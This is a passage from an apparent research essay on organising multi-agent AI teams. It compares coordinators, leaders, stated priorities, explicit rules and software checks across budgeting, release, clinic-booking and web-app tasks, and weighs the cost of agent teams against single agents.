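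In one setting, 4 to 16 agents working for researchers shared an overnight budget too small for all their jobs. The score was the value of the finished jobs as a share of the best achievable value. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message one another scored 30%, and the coordinator scored 64%. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%.

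Adding a team leader with no jobs of its own raised scores by 13 to 57 percentage points, depending on the leader's instructions and the size of the team. The leader helped both when it alone could change jobs and when it could only give advice. But every leader was also told to put the budget where it would do the most good rather than divide it equally, and the coordinator had no such instruction. The gain could therefore have come from having a leader or from a clear priority.

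Another setting separates the two. Four agents each had a software fix to get into a release before a deadline, and in the hardest version they shared one testing machine that had time to test only three of the fixes. The table shows the value of the released fixes as a percentage of the best possible.

| Arrangement | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 79% | 79% |
| Team | 65% | 55% |
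| Team with a leader but no guidance | 38% | 44% |
| Team told the order of importance, no leader | 97% | 67% |
| Same, and told to drop the last fix | 83% | 95% |
| Team with a leader, all told the order | 45% | 67% |
| Same, and the leader drops the last fix at once | 95% | 96% |

A leader without guidance made both teams worse. Opus 5 agents that knew the fixes' order of importance did very well without a leader, and so did Sonnet 5 agents once they also knew that the last fix had to be dropped. Adding a leader to the Opus 5 team that knew the order apparently halved its score, unless the leader dropped a fix immediately. The conditions with a stated order had only four or five runs each, so the figures are uncertain, but differences of 50 points are hard to attribute to chance.

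These teams had an advantage over the coordinator because nobody told the coordinator the order of priorities. Deciding what matters most was the hard part of the task, and in the best conditions someone outside the team had already done it. A builder should state the priorities if possible, since a leader who doesn't have them may only add another opinion. Leaders also lowered accuracy in the hierarchical persona teams of Muralidharan and colleagues, where any member could have answered the questions alone.

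The clinic teams had another kind of gap, in which an agent had the facts about an urgent patient but didn't book the visit. Agents had to find same-day appointments for urgent patients in a full calendar, which meant moving a routine patient and rebooking them. In some versions, the facts about a patient's urgency arrived over several calls. For 80% of the patients that Opus 5 teams failed to book in these versions, some agent had all the facts by the end. Many of the agents offered a later day instead. Paliskara and colleagues then gave every agent three explicit rules: don't send an urgent patient away with an alternative to a same-day visit, act on information about a patient even if it comes from another caller, and make the booking before ending the call. Success rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5.

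Sometimes changing the software is a better remedy than assigning roles. When agents arranged group meals and trips, they often placed the order before reading a message about what one user needed. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 cases without changing anything, 45.5% succeeded. Letting only a leader place the order gave almost the same result, 47.4%. When the software blocked orders until the agent had read its messages, 73.1% succeeded. An agent with a considerate persona would presumably have had the same trouble, since it couldn't consider a request it hadn't read.

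### What a team costs

A well-organised team is worth using only if its results justify its cost. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compared single agents with teams on building 50 web applications, each with a database, an interface and other parts that had to work together. In each team, a lead agent was told to split the work, delegate it to up to five other agents at a time, and then combine and check the results. The score is the share of tests the finished applications passed. "Effort" is a setting for how long the model reasons.

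| Model and effort | Single agent | Cost per application | Team | Cost per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6 Sol, medium | 77.6% | $1.22 | 84.9% | $3.07 |
| GPT 6 Sol, maximum | 89.0% | $4.82 | 90.4% | $8.54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5% | $4.08 | 91.2% | $9.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 89.8% | $23.77 | 93.2% | $122 |

At maximum effort, a team cost 1.8 times as much as one agent with Sol and 5.1 times as much with Opus 5.5, and the ratios at medium effort fell in between. Of the four differences in score, only Sol's 7.3-point gain at medium effort was statistically significant. Raising a single Sol agent's effort instead gained 11.4 points, but cost more than the team and took three times as long. One Opus 5.5 agent at medium effort scored slightly higher than the Sol team at maximum effort, for less than half the price.

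Most of the extra cost came from context. Every agent needs the specification and a record of its own work, and the system sends both to the model again at each step. Teams can save time. At maximum effort, Sol's teams finished in 28 minutes, compared with 38 for the single agent, but Opus's teams took more than twice as long as the single agent. Opus's lead usually wrote an agreement on how the parts would fit together, then sent out builders and testers in turn.

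None of these teams did significantly worse than a single agent, unlike many of the programming teams in *Aligning AI Teams*. This may be because the lead had explicit instructions to combine the parts and check the result. But the tasks, models and measures differed, and each arrangement ran only once, so the comparison can't establish this.

### A duty with an owner and a personality

A builder worried about safety could add a persona to a coder's prompt: "You are a cautious engineer who cares deeply about patients." Or the builder could add an instruction: "Before we finish, run the complete program on the training data, count the missed cases, and fix whatever causes them, in any file."

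Like the cardiologist persona, the first line leaves the agent to guess what to do. The agent may write its own part carefully and never look at the other seven. Giving all eight coders the same personality would not settle which of them should run the finished program. The duty, by contrast, specifies an action, when it is due and which agent must do it. It also comes with the permission it requires, since a safety lead that can't edit the other coders' files can only point out problems in them. The builder can check the log to see whether the agent did its duty, which is hard to do for a trait like caution.

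The safety study has some evidence that it matters who owns a duty, not just how the duty is worded. It gave much the same responsibility, with the same freedom to fix other agents' work, either to every coder or to one. On the sepsis task, giving it to one worked better. A designated owner isn't always necessary, though. In the clinic, every agent received the same rules and performance rose sharply, probably because each call already belonged to a particular agent. The nine programmers, by contrast, had divided up the rest of the work but left no one responsible for the finished program.

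None of these studies separates the effect of a duty from that of a personality. Riedl varied personas but assigned no duties. Srinivasan and colleagues varied duties, as did Paliskara and colleagues, but neither group gave agents different personalities. The safety lead also received a title, a task and extra authority at once, and the title alone might have prompted some of the behaviour associated with such posts.

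A direct test could use the sepsis task with four kinds of team, in which one coder has a cautious persona, the duty to test and repair the finished program, both, or neither. Every coder would have permission to change any file, so authority would be the same across teams. The transcripts would show whether anyone ran the program, and the results on the test patients would show whether doing so helped. If a persona can replace a duty, teams with only the persona should run the finished program more often than teams with neither. If it can't, the persona might still make the coder with the duty more thorough, which would appear as a difference between teams with both and teams with only the duty.
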